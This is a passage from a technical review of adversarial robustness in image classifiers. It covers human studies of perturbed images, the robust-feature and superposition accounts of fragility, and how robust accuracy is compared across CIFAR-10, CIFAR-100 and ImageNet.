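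Attacks computed on robust networks affect people far more than attacks computed on ordinary ones. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered ImageNet photographs by up to 30 in ℓ2 norm and showed them for 200 milliseconds to online raters, who chose from nine kinds of animal. Changes computed on an ordinary network had almost no effect on the raters' answers. Changes computed on an adversarially trained network of the same architecture led raters to give an answer that didn't match the original label about 90% of the time. Such changes could also steer raters to a class chosen in advance 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference.

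These changes are much larger than the standard ImageNet benchmark allows. Changing every pixel value in a 224 × 224 image by 4/255, the benchmark's limit, gives an ℓ2 length of about 6. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a length of 30 is still small by comparison.

A plausible explanation is that ordinary networks respond to faint patterns that people ignore, so an attacker can fool the network by changing only those patterns. Adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to them, so the attacker has to change features that people use too. If so, as networks improve, a growing share of their errors probably comes from images whose original label people can no longer recognise. The 28% that Bartoldson and colleagues found for their record network would then be too high for earlier, weaker networks.

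Robust networks still classify many images differently from people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two robust ImageNet networks would classify differently. Sixty people then chose between the two networks' answers, with ten people judging each picture. The four networks in the study agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. Their average had to be about 50%, because each choice matched exactly one of the two networks. But no network did clearly better than the others, and one that classified pictures as people do would have reached about 86%.

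The team also tested 17 other robust networks, which had no part in making the pictures. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust networks did not agree with people more often. The study shows that the mistakes robust networks make are not, in general, the ones people make. It doesn't show how often a benchmark attack changes an image so much that its label no longer fits, because these pictures were not small alterations of photographs.

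### Networks that ignore a real change

A network is too sensitive if its answer changes when the object in the picture has not, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the picture now shows something else. Standard benchmarks always treat the original label as correct, so they penalise excessive sensitivity but reward excessive invariance.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied the second failure on MNIST's handwritten digits. For each image, they found the closest example of a different digit among slightly rotated or shifted training images, and used it to alter the original within an ℓ∞ limit. They also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

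| Limit | How the team made the change | Images that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Automatically | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Automatically | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

A network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4 gave the original label to 96% of the automatically altered digits, but its answers matched people's on only 63% of them. They matched on only 12% of the digits altered by hand at the same limit. The proof of robustness was mathematically correct, but it guaranteed labels that people no longer accepted.

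Adversarial training had the same side effect. On the digits that people had relabelled at a limit of 0.3, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time and a PGD-trained network never did. Networks trained at larger radii agreed with people less often. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but did not remove it.

This weakens the claim by Bartoldson and colleagues that perfect robustness on CIFAR-10 is impossible because some attacked images no longer fit their labels. A network can score higher than people on such images by keeping the original label, as the MNIST network did. Nobody has found overlapping classes in CIFAR-10 at 8/255, so no error on the benchmark is known to be unavoidable. When an altered photograph of a horse looks like a dog, that suggests a real photograph of a dog could lie nearby, but doesn't prove it. The deceptive images do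 rule out a classifier that scores 100% on the benchmark and also gives the same labels as people.

Adversarial training may also make CIFAR-10 networks too invariant. In a preliminary check, the ten-step attack used in training turned a picture of a horse into something between a horse and a dog, which would still have been labelled "horse" during training.

### The norm as a stand-in for appearance

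Choosing a better radius can't solve the problem. Suppose a photograph is at distance 5 from the nearest picture that people would label differently, and at distance 9 from a shifted copy of itself, which they would label the same. A network that is robust only up to distance 4 may misclassify the shifted copy, but one that is robust up to distance 9 must mislabel the picture at distance 5.

A distance measure that always placed pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes would prevent this. But Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had one could classify every picture correctly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled picture.

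They also give examples from photographs. A change with an ℓ2 length of 19 can replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length is imperceptible. For CIFAR-10, they cite *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018), which found that changes of 25/255 can reliably fool human labellers. Other researchers have tried to train CIFAR-10 networks to withstand changes of 32/255, which may require the networks to ignore real changes of class.

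A norm limit also excludes many changes that people handle easily. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that people barely notice a slight rotation, although it can put the image far from the original in pixel distance. Zimmerli and colleagues laid geometric patterns over photographs at up to about half opacity, and six people choosing from ten classes averaged more than 93% accuracy at every opacity. Most of the networks they compared often did much worse, even with the faintest pattern.

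Researchers have looked for distances that match human vision more closely. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) compared several measures with the smallest changes people could notice, and none matched. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that LPIPS, which compares two images by a network's internal responses to them, correlated well with how noticeable an attack was. But even a perfect measure of visibility would not show whether an image's correct label had changed, since a horse under visible noise is still a horse.

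The choice of threat model can therefore make a task look harder or easier than it is. Based on the CIFAR-10 raters' count, excluding attacked images that no longer match their original labels would raise the best network's accuracy by at most about six points. Nobody has measured how much its accuracy would fall if the test included all the larger changes that leave images recognisable to people.

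## What measurements inside trained networks show

Ordinary networks seem to respond to faint patterns that people ignore. Several teams have looked for such patterns, or for some other cause of fragility, in what the networks learn. Each possible cause implies a different way to make robustness easier to achieve.

### Robust and non-robust features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) treat a classifier as a weighted sum of features. A feature is any function that turns an image into a number, such as how furry the picture looks. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is useful if its value times the label is positive on average. It is robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each image.

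A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. The weak features in Tsipras's example are all of this kind. Ordinary training favours any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust.

To find out whether real photographs contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues built a peculiar training set from CIFAR-10.

1. Give each class a fixed target class, such as frogs for dogs and deer for cats.
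2. Change each training photograph slightly, by an ℓ2 length of at most 0.5, so that an ordinary network gives the target class.
3. Label the changed photograph with the target class.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

Every label in this set looks wrong to a person. A network that learned from what people see would call an ordinary dog a frog and score close to zero on the test. The new network scored 43.7%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the original images. The score was 63.3% when the target classes were chosen at random. The tiny changes therefore carried information about frogs that also applied to new photographs of frogs. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports the same kind of feature in medical images.

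Shared features would also explain why an attack on one network often fools another. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the mislabelled images. Attacks computed on the original network transferred most often to the architectures that had learned most from those images.

They also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training photograph, they started from an unrelated photograph and altered it until the two produced nearly the same activations in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the altered images produced a network with some robustness on the real test set, so at least part of the cause lies in the data. But little of the robustness carried over at the usual radius of 8/255. When Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment for *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, robust accuracy at that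 radius was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% after adversarial training.

### Replies to the feature account

An attack that pushes an image of a dog towards "frog" might make it slightly greener, which would add a trace of a robust feature. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested for this by training a linear classifier on the mislabelled images using only ten features known to be robust. With random targets, it classified 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so some of the original 63.3% result came from robust features. (Goh gives the original result as 88%, which appears to be the figure for a subset of ImageNet.) With fixed targets, it scored 6.8%, worse than guessing. The 43.7% result with fixed targets is therefore the safer evidence for non-robust features.

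Nakkiran (2019) showed in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* that some attacks use no such features. His attack searches for a change that fools one network while ten others, trained separately on the same data, still give the right answer. It fooled the targeted network 98.6% of the time but a new network only 0.8% of the time, whereas PGD's changes transferred 52.1% of the time. A network trained on mislabelled images made with his attack classified 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 23.7% for one trained on PGD's images. His attack's changes exploited quirks of a single network and contained almost nothing that another network could learn from.

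He also built a task in which fragility comes entirely from training. The images are all black (−1) or all white (+1), with pixel noise of up to 0.1, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. But after a network had fitted 10,000 of these images almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel could flip its answer on nearly every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. Bubeck and Sellke's law suggests this would happen, because fitting noisy labels forces a function to change quickly.

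In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results. They had claimed that many adversarial examples, but not all, come from useful features, and that removing a network's quirks would therefore not be enough to prevent them.

How often attacks change features that networks share, rather than affecting only one network, seems to depend on the radius. Crawford and colleagues trained four extra copies of each network from different random starts and checked whether a successful attack also changed the copies' answers. On ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, many of the weakest attacks affected only the network under attack, while stronger ones mostly affected the copies too. On adversarially trained networks, attacks needed a radius of about 32/255 before they changed shared features to the same degree. But a larger change also pushes an image further past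 the decision boundary, and the attack may transfer to the copies for that reason alone.

Two papers cast doubt on how useful non-robust features are. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that these features help little when a network learns without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of a picture, and regard them as shortcuts specific to one way of training. They also found that networks trained without labels on robust features were still largely fragile under AutoAttack. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the ordinary networks on those images.

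The feature account explains well why ordinary training produces fragile networks and why robust ones tend to lose clean accuracy, but it doesn't imply a limit on how robust a classifier could be. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a distribution on which ordinary training learns a fragile classifier even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists.

### The dimension of a network's class regions

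Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, study the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a given class, such as "cat", with probability above 0.9. This class region, which they call a "perceptual manifold", includes images that no camera would take. If the region for "cat" reaches into almost every part of the space of images, then any photograph of a dog is close to an image that the network confidently classifies as a cat.

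To sample a region, they start from random noise, repeatedly adjust the pixels to raise the probability of the class, and stop once it passes 0.9. They then use the participation ratio to measure how many directions the samples spread out in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along their principal directions, which are all at right angles,

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

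For images with three pixels, variances of 4, 4 and 0 give 8²/32, or 2. Variances of 9, 1 and 0 give 10²/82, or about 1.2, because nearly all the variance is in one direction. Equal variances in every direction of CIFAR-10's image space would give the maximum of 3,072.

The ratio was about 3,060 for an ordinary wide residual network with no robustness, about 250 for the most robust networks, and about 10 for real photographs of a single class. Across 18 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, though Salvatore and colleagues plot this trend without giving a correlation coefficient. They found the same pattern on ImageNet, where an ordinary network's regions had a ratio above 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Not every network fit the trend closely. One CIFAR-10 network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs, only slightly below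 the ordinary network's.

A simple model connects the ratio to fragility. It replaces the class region with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a cube of D dimensions. The squared distance from a random point in the cube to the ellipsoid is then, on average, about

(D − d)/6 + [ max(0, √(d/6) − R) ]²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, each of which adds 1/6. The second measures how far the point lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge in the remaining directions. With D = 3,072 and R about 19, as in the simulations by Salvatore and colleagues, the formula gives 510 for 10 dimensions and 470 for 250. In the simulations, the squared distance fell to about 50 for an ellipsoid with all 3,072 dimensions.

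The model predicts that higher-dimensional regions are closer, but its distances are too large to fit real attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the 1.74 that an attack at 8/255 can cover. If the model were right, even an ordinary network would usually be safe. The predicted distance also barely changes between 250 dimensions and 10, so the model gives little reason to think the best networks would gain much by matching photographs.

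### Does high dimension cause fragility?

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks can't become robust until their class regions have dimensions as low as those of human concepts. But their samples start as noise, and a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio (a measure of dimension) of about 3,063 with no network involved. A tiny change to a noise image is enough to make an ordinary network confident that it shows a cat, so the samples are still almost pure noise when the search stops, and their ratio has to be near 3,060. It is remarkable that such a small change is enough, but that is adversarial fragility measured on noise instead of photographs, so it can't also be an independent explanation of fragility.

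The threshold of 0.9 also affects networks unequally. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on test images, while robust ones are typically 60% to 70% confident even when they are right. A robust network's region therefore leaves out most real photographs of the class. On Bartoldson's record network, the search failed to produce any samples for horses. Halving all of a network's scores would not change its answers, and therefore would not change its true robust accuracy, but it would shrink every region and could lower the ratio.

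Nobody varied the dimension experimentally. The 18 networks differ in architecture, training images, loss and much else. Adversarial training could also lower the ratio and raise robust accuracy without either change causing the other. A better test would be to penalise confident answers on noise, keep the rest of the training the same, and measure whether accuracy under AutoAttack rises.

The ratio of 10 for human concepts comes only from photographs. People also recognise cats in drawings, in odd colours and through visible noise, so the set of images they would call cats is larger than any photo collection. Noise alone wouldn't close the gap, because if pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every photograph raises the ratio only from 10 to about 13. Nobody has measured the effect of drawings and other renditions.

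The comparison also uses two different ways of sampling. An ordinary network confidently recognises most photographs of cats, so photographs drawn from its own "cat" region would also have a ratio of about 10. The figure of 3,060 appears only when the search starts from noise, and nobody can run that search on a person.

The samples are better evidence that robust networks have moved closer to human perception. Samples from ordinary networks look like noise, but for a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, some samples from its lowest-dimensional classes are recognisable as deer, dogs and horses. The ratios for those classes were 80, 133 and 140.

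### Superposition

Another explanation concerns how networks store features. Each hidden layer turns an image into a list of numbers, and researchers often assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with 20 numbers can have only 20 directions at right angles to one another, but it can store many more features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap usually does little harm because any one image contains only a few of the features.

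An attacker can make the overlaps add up. Suppose the direction for "whiskers" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions for 50 unrelated features. Adding each of the 50 at a strength of 0.2 raises the reading for whiskers by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1, as much as real whiskers at full strength. Goodfellow's explanation of the panda applied the same arithmetic to pixels.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks trained to encode 100 features in 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When features appeared less often, the networks stored more of them and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real ImageNet network, Gorton and Lewis could neither control superposition nor measure it directly. But they found that a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rebuilds a layer's activity from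 a few features at a time, made smaller errors on more robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition.

The feature and superposition accounts may describe the same process. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the same kind of small network with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training discarded exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer features for the network to pack together. But Elimadi made the weak features 30 times smaller than the strong ones, so keeping them would have done little to improve the network's performance under attack. Real features may not divide so clearly into strong and weak.

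In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test on image classifiers. In small artificial networks, they found no successful attacks when every class had its own dimension, and robustness fell as more classes shared the same space. They then trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a bottleneck, a narrow layer that all information must pass through before the network chooses among the ten classes. The table shows accuracy on clean images, on images with common corruptions such as blur and noise, and under a PGD attack at 2/255.

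| Width of bottleneck | Clean | Corrupted | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |

As the bottleneck narrowed, accuracy on corrupted images fell along with accuracy on clean images, while accuracy under attack stayed low. Stevinson and colleagues infer that reduced capacity alone doesn't explain the vulnerability to attack.

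The same results are evidence against superposition in this layer being the main cause of adversarial vulnerability. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 points. Of the clean images that each network classified correctly, 15% were still classified correctly under attack with the wide bottleneck, compared with 20% with the narrow one. Earlier layers may also hold features in superposition, which the experiment didn't control. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, and they accept that vulnerability can arise in other ways.

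The overlaps between class directions did affect which scores the attacks changed. At a width of 2, they closely predicted how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89, but at a width of 10 the correlation was only 0.16. Superposition can therefore help determine which changes an attack makes, even when removing it from one layer barely affects how often attacks succeed.

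### What would make robustness easier

If non-robust features are the main problem, more data won't help as long as ordinary training can still use those features. Carmon's result fits this, since half a million extra photographs gave an ordinarily trained network no robustness. Robustness should become easier to achieve once the training method or the data discourages the use of non-robust features, though the network should lose some accuracy on clean inputs.

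The class-region account implies that anything that makes a network less confident about images unlike real photographs should improve robustness, even without adversarial training. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that generated images improve robustness because they bring class regions closer to the real data. But generated images also counteract robust overfitting, which could also explain the improvement.

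If superposition makes networks fragile, giving each feature more room should help, either with a larger network or with a task that needs fewer features. Adversarially trained networks do become more robust as they grow. But an ordinarily trained WRN-28-10 has no robustness, even though its last hidden layer has 640 numbers for only ten classes, so spare room is not enough unless training also pushes the network to use it. Gorton and Lewis expect that a robust network must store fewer features than a fragile one of the same size. Stevinson and colleagues doubt that size alone will solve the problem, because larger networks also learn more features.

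All three remedies change the data, the network or the training, so any errors they removed would not have been intrinsic to the task. Only the feature account's remedy, filtering the training images, has been tested directly on real photographs at the usual radius. It recovered 2 of the 62 points that adversarial training achieved.

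## Comparing difficulty across datasets and perturbation types

Researchers often judge how hard a dataset or a kind of attack is by the accuracy that adversarial training reaches. But this accuracy also depends on the training data, the networks, the attack and the amount of work that went into each dataset. On RobustBench, the best single networks without added tricks reach 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, but this gap alone does not show that CIFAR-100 is much harder.

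### Adversarial training as a yardstick

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, wanted to compare a model's resistance to very different attacks, including pixel changes, warping, adversarial fog and adversarial snow. The sizes of these attacks have no common unit. A limit of 8 on a pixel's value means nothing next to a limit of 2,048 on the numbers that generate fog. Kang and colleagues therefore calibrated each attack by adversarial training:

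1. Train networks of one fixed architecture against the attack, doubling its size from one network to the next.
2. At each size, record the best accuracy that any of these networks keeps under the attack. This is the adversarial training accuracy, or ATA.
3. Pick six sizes at which the ATAs come closest to those of the ℓ∞ attack.
4. Measure another model's accuracy at the same six sizes and divide by the reference.

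The result is a score called Unforeseen Attack Robustness:

UAR = 100 × (sum of the model's six accuracies) / (sum of the six ATAs)

The table gives a worked example for the ℓ∞ attack on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The example uses real references and an invented model.

| Radius (out of 255) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (ATA) | 84.6% | 82.1% | 76.2% | 66.9% | 40.1% | 12.9% | 362.8 |
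| Example model | 80% | 74% | 60% | 35% | 8% | 0% | 257 |

The model scores 100 × 257/362.8, or 71. A score near 100 means that a model does about as well as a defence that knew the attack in advance, according to OpenAI's blog post on the method, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019). Scores above 100 are possible because the reference, which Kang and colleagues call an "approximate ceiling", is only what one architecture reached with one training recipe. If a better recipe raised every reference by a tenth, the example model's score would fall from 71 to 64 even though the model had not changed.

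The score works well for comparing models under the same attack because they share a reference. Kang and colleagues tested 87 adversarially trained models against 87 attack settings and found that robustness to one type of attack often didn't carry over to others. No model scored well against fog unless it had trained on fog, and training against large ℓ∞ changes could make a network weaker against ℓ1 changes, which are limited by their sum across pixels.

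Using the references to rank the attacks is much less reliable. Kang and colleagues chose the attack sizes to make the references similar, so similar references are little evidence of similar difficulty. At the largest sizes, the references still range from 1.1% for one JPEG-based attack to 64.7% for fog. But the team stopped enlarging an attack once accuracy fell below 25% or people could no longer recognise the images, so the fogged images presumably became unrecognisable before accuracy fell that far. The team also doubted that PGD finds the worst possible fog, and a weak attack would make the fog reference too high.

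Even the ℓ∞ references depend heavily on the test. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the reference accuracy is 71.3% for a small network, while Mądry's much larger network has 44% accuracy under AutoAttack. Kang's attack pushes each image towards one randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder for the attacker than reaching the closest wrong class. In experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, attacks aimed at a particular class needed changes roughly 1.5 to 2 times as long as attacks that accepted any error (2.2 to 3.9 times the squared length).

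Training can also go wrong. Kang and colleagues trained three networks against ℓ∞ changes and warping together, doubling both limits from one network to the next. The networks scored 68, 35 and 69 against ℓ∞ changes. The difficulty of the task seems unlikely to explain the second network's low score.

### What later versions changed

A revised version of the paper averaged UAR over several attacks. As the ℓ∞ training radius grew past 8/255, UAR against ℓ∞ attacks kept rising but the average fell, so ranking networks by ℓ∞ robustness alone would have favoured those that were less robust overall.

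In 2023, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues rewrote *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* and stopped scoring models relative to adversarial training. Their new score, UA2, is a model's average accuracy under eight attacks at fixed sizes. A ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 changes averages 13.9%, with 39.7% against the JPEG attack and 0.3% against Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons. The same architecture trained against ℓ∞ changes averages 10.0%. A given model's UA2 does not change when adversarial training improves, but it does depend on how strong the designers made each attack.

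Kaufmann and colleagues also tested people, which gives a baseline that doesn't depend on how a model is trained. By majority vote, four raters per image classified 95.4% of clean images and 91.2% of attacked images correctly. Under Kaleidoscope they were right on 93.0%, so most of the ResNet-50's failures there were on images that people could still classify. As with the CIFAR-10 raters, though, the attacks targeted networks, not people.

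The best model on the benchmark, a version of DINOv2, averages 27.7%, but that figure may be too high because it comes from attacks that use PGD. Under ordinary ℓ∞ attacks at 4/255, PGD left the same model with 15.3% accuracy, while two of AutoAttack's components reduced its accuracy to zero.

### Published scores on three datasets

*VanillaBench* covers 186 robust models from RobustBench. The last two columns below show how many percentage points of clean accuracy these models lose on average compared with ordinary models of the same architecture, first for all matched models and then for exact matches only.

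| Dataset and limit | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Loss, all matches | Loss, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 7.92 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 4.04 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 13.96 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 8.52 (30 models) |

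Of the 184 matches, 94 are approximate, because nobody had published an ordinary result for the exact architecture. This matters a great deal on CIFAR-100, where *VanillaBench* compares a 70-layer network with 75.13% clean accuracy to a baseline of 95.34%. That baseline is the figure it gives for the stand-in architecture on CIFAR-10, and it is almost 15 points above the 80.75% it lists for an ordinary WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100. This looks like a mistake, so the exact matches are the safer guide on CIFAR-100, although there are only ten. For exact matches on CIFAR-10, one figure caption gives a loss of 4.8 to 7.8 points, while the tables give a range of 2.2 to 15.8.

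The averages include failed defences. Four of the CIFAR-10 models have robust accuracy below 1.5%, and leaving them out raises the mean from 53.4% to 55.7%. *VanillaBench* also uses AutoAttack's figures even where a stronger attack has since lowered them, as with MeanSparse.

The ranking of the datasets depends on the measure. Mean robust accuracy is higher on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. But robust accuracy as a share of clean accuracy is slightly higher on ImageNet, at 64% against 61%, and the two datasets are level when the four failed defences are excluded. CIFAR-100 ranks last on every measure, even though ImageNet has ten times as many classes.

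### Classes, images and labels

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images of the same size, and researchers usually attack both with perturbations of up to 8/255. RobustBench has results for several training recipes on both datasets with the same architecture, WRN-70-16. The table compares three of these recipes, using figures from its leaderboards. Boundary error is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

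| Recipe | Dataset | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal, no extra data | CIFAR-10 | 85.29% | 57.14% | 28.2 points |
| | CIFAR-100 | 60.86% | 30.03% | 30.8 points |
| Gowal, extra data | CIFAR-10 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 25.2 points |
| | CIFAR-100 | 69.15% | 36.88% | 32.3 points |
| Wang, 50 million generated images | CIFAR-10 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.6 points |
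| | CIFAR-100 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 32.6 points |

Robust accuracy is 27 to 29 points lower on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 under all three recipes, mostly because clean accuracy is lower. With Wang's recipe, 18 of the 28 points come from images that the CIFAR-100 network would get wrong without any attack, and the other 10 come from boundary error. Of the three recipes, those that used more data had lower boundary error on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, where the gain in robust accuracy came from better clean accuracy.

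The larger number of classes could explain this. CIFAR-100 includes several kinds of tree, for example, and an attacker may need only a small change to turn one into another. But CIFAR-100 also has fewer training images per class (500, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10), and a generator trained on so few may produce less useful images. The two explanations would have different remedies, but they cannot be separated using the leaderboards because CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 in both respects.

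Wrong labels are another possible cause. A perfect classifier loses one percentage point of accuracy for every 1% of test images with a wrong label, whether or not anyone attacks it. *VanillaBench* lists the best ordinary accuracy as 99.50% on CIFAR-10, 96.08% on CIFAR-100 and 91.00% on ImageNet. Unpredictable test-label errors can therefore account for at most about 4 points on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet. Wrong training labels could do further harm, since a network that memorises them can become fragile, as in Nakkiran's black and white images.

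### Radius and research effort

ImageNet ranks above CIFAR-100 in large part because its standard radius is smaller. Kaufmann and colleagues used two of AutoAttack's components to attack a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet at 8/255. Its accuracy was 33.8% at 4/255, the ImageNet standard, and nearly halved to 18.4% at 8/255, the CIFAR standard. The effect across the leaderboard could be larger or smaller, because a network trained at 8/255 is not the best one to test at 4/255.

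The two CIFAR-10 threat models are also hard to compare. The average robust accuracy is 23 points higher under the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 than under the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, but each limit allows changes that the other forbids. An ℓ2 attacker can change a single pixel by 0.5, and an ℓ∞ attacker can make a change with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74.

Researchers have also put far more work into some datasets than others. RobustBench lists more than twice as many defended models for CIFAR-10 as for CIFAR-100 under the ℓ∞ limit. The best CIFAR-100 network still uses Wang's 2023 recipe, and the leaderboard has no CIFAR-100 version of Bartoldson's larger run, which added three points on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, web-scale training raised the best accuracy under AutoAttack by more than 11 points in one step, although the task itself had not become easier.

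Restricting a comparison to models without extra data does not help much, because RobustBench does not count generated images as extra data. A network trained on 50 million generated images falls in the same category as one trained only on the original 50,000 photographs.

### Image resolution

Larger images give an attacker more pixels to change. To measure how this affects robustness, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels across, which kept the content and classes fixed. They used three collections: 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 kinds of food, and pictures from 10 AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator. For each collection and size, they trained four architectures in four ways, including adversarial training, which made 192 networks. They then searched for the smallest change that would fool each network on each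 image.

The table shows how large a change fooled the most robust network on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. It gives each size as a typical change per pixel value (the root mean square) and a total ℓ2 length, both calculated from the mean squared error.

| Collection | Per pixel, 64 px | Per pixel, 400 px | Total length, 64 px | Total length, 400 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 6.6/255 | 1.7/255 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
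| Food | 4.5/255 | 1.9/255 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI generators | 2.2/255 | 0.4/255 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

Whether higher resolution makes robustness harder to achieve depends on how the threat model measures a change. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as resolution rises, which is clearly true when the change is measured per pixel. But the total length of the change grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, so larger images would look safer under a fixed ℓ2 limit.

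The most robust network also varied with size, except on the food pictures, where it was always an adversarially trained ResNet-50. On the seeds, the squared change needed fell by a factor of 15 between the best networks at each size, but only by a factor of 5.6 for the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The factor for that architecture was almost the same on the food pictures.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the extra fragility at higher resolution. For a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the task itself cannot be the cause. Suppose a classifier first shrinks a 400-pixel image to 64 pixels by averaging neighbouring pixels. If an attacker can change each original pixel by at most 8/255, each average can also change by at most 8/255. The classifier can then apply the best 64-pixel classifier and be just as robust. So the optimal robust error cannot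 rise with resolution, and any extra fragility must come from the networks or their training.

How the network shrinks the image matters too. One of the four architectures resizes every picture to 224 pixels before classifying it. When it had no defence, an attacker still needed only about half as much squared change to fool it at 400 pixels as at 256. One possible reason is that some resizing methods read only some of the pixels in a large image, so an attacker can concentrate on those.

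The task made a large difference even for images of the same size. At 400 pixels, fooling the best network about which AI generator made a picture took less than a quarter of the per-pixel change that food pictures required. A generator may leave only faint traces, which an attacker might be able to erase completely. Some of the difficulty would then be intrinsic to the task, but the experiment did not test this.

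### Tasks with other kinds of output

Comparisons are even harder when the output is not a single label. Semantic segmentation, for example, assigns a class to every pixel. Researchers usually score it by the share of pixels labeled correctly or by intersection over union, which is the area where the prediction and the true object overlap divided by the area covered by either.

Suppose an object covers 100 pixels of a 1,000-pixel image. Under attack, a network finds 80 of them and wrongly marks 20 background pixels as part of the object. Its pixel accuracy is 96%, its intersection over union for the object is 80/120, or 67%, and if a single wrong pixel counted as a failure, its score on the image would be zero. None of these figures is comparable with 73.71% on CIFAR-10, where one successful change makes the whole image count as a failure. A segmentation attacker also has to find one change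 that makes the network mislabel many pixels at once, so the attack may be further from the worst case.

### What a comparison can prove

A model's robust accuracy is a lower bound on what is achievable, provided the attack missed few errors, so a low result shows only that the methods tried so far have failed to do better. Wang's result means that the optimal robust error on CIFAR-100 is at most about 57%, and it could be far lower. Mądry's 44% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was also only a lower bound in 2018, and researchers have since improved on it by about 30 points.

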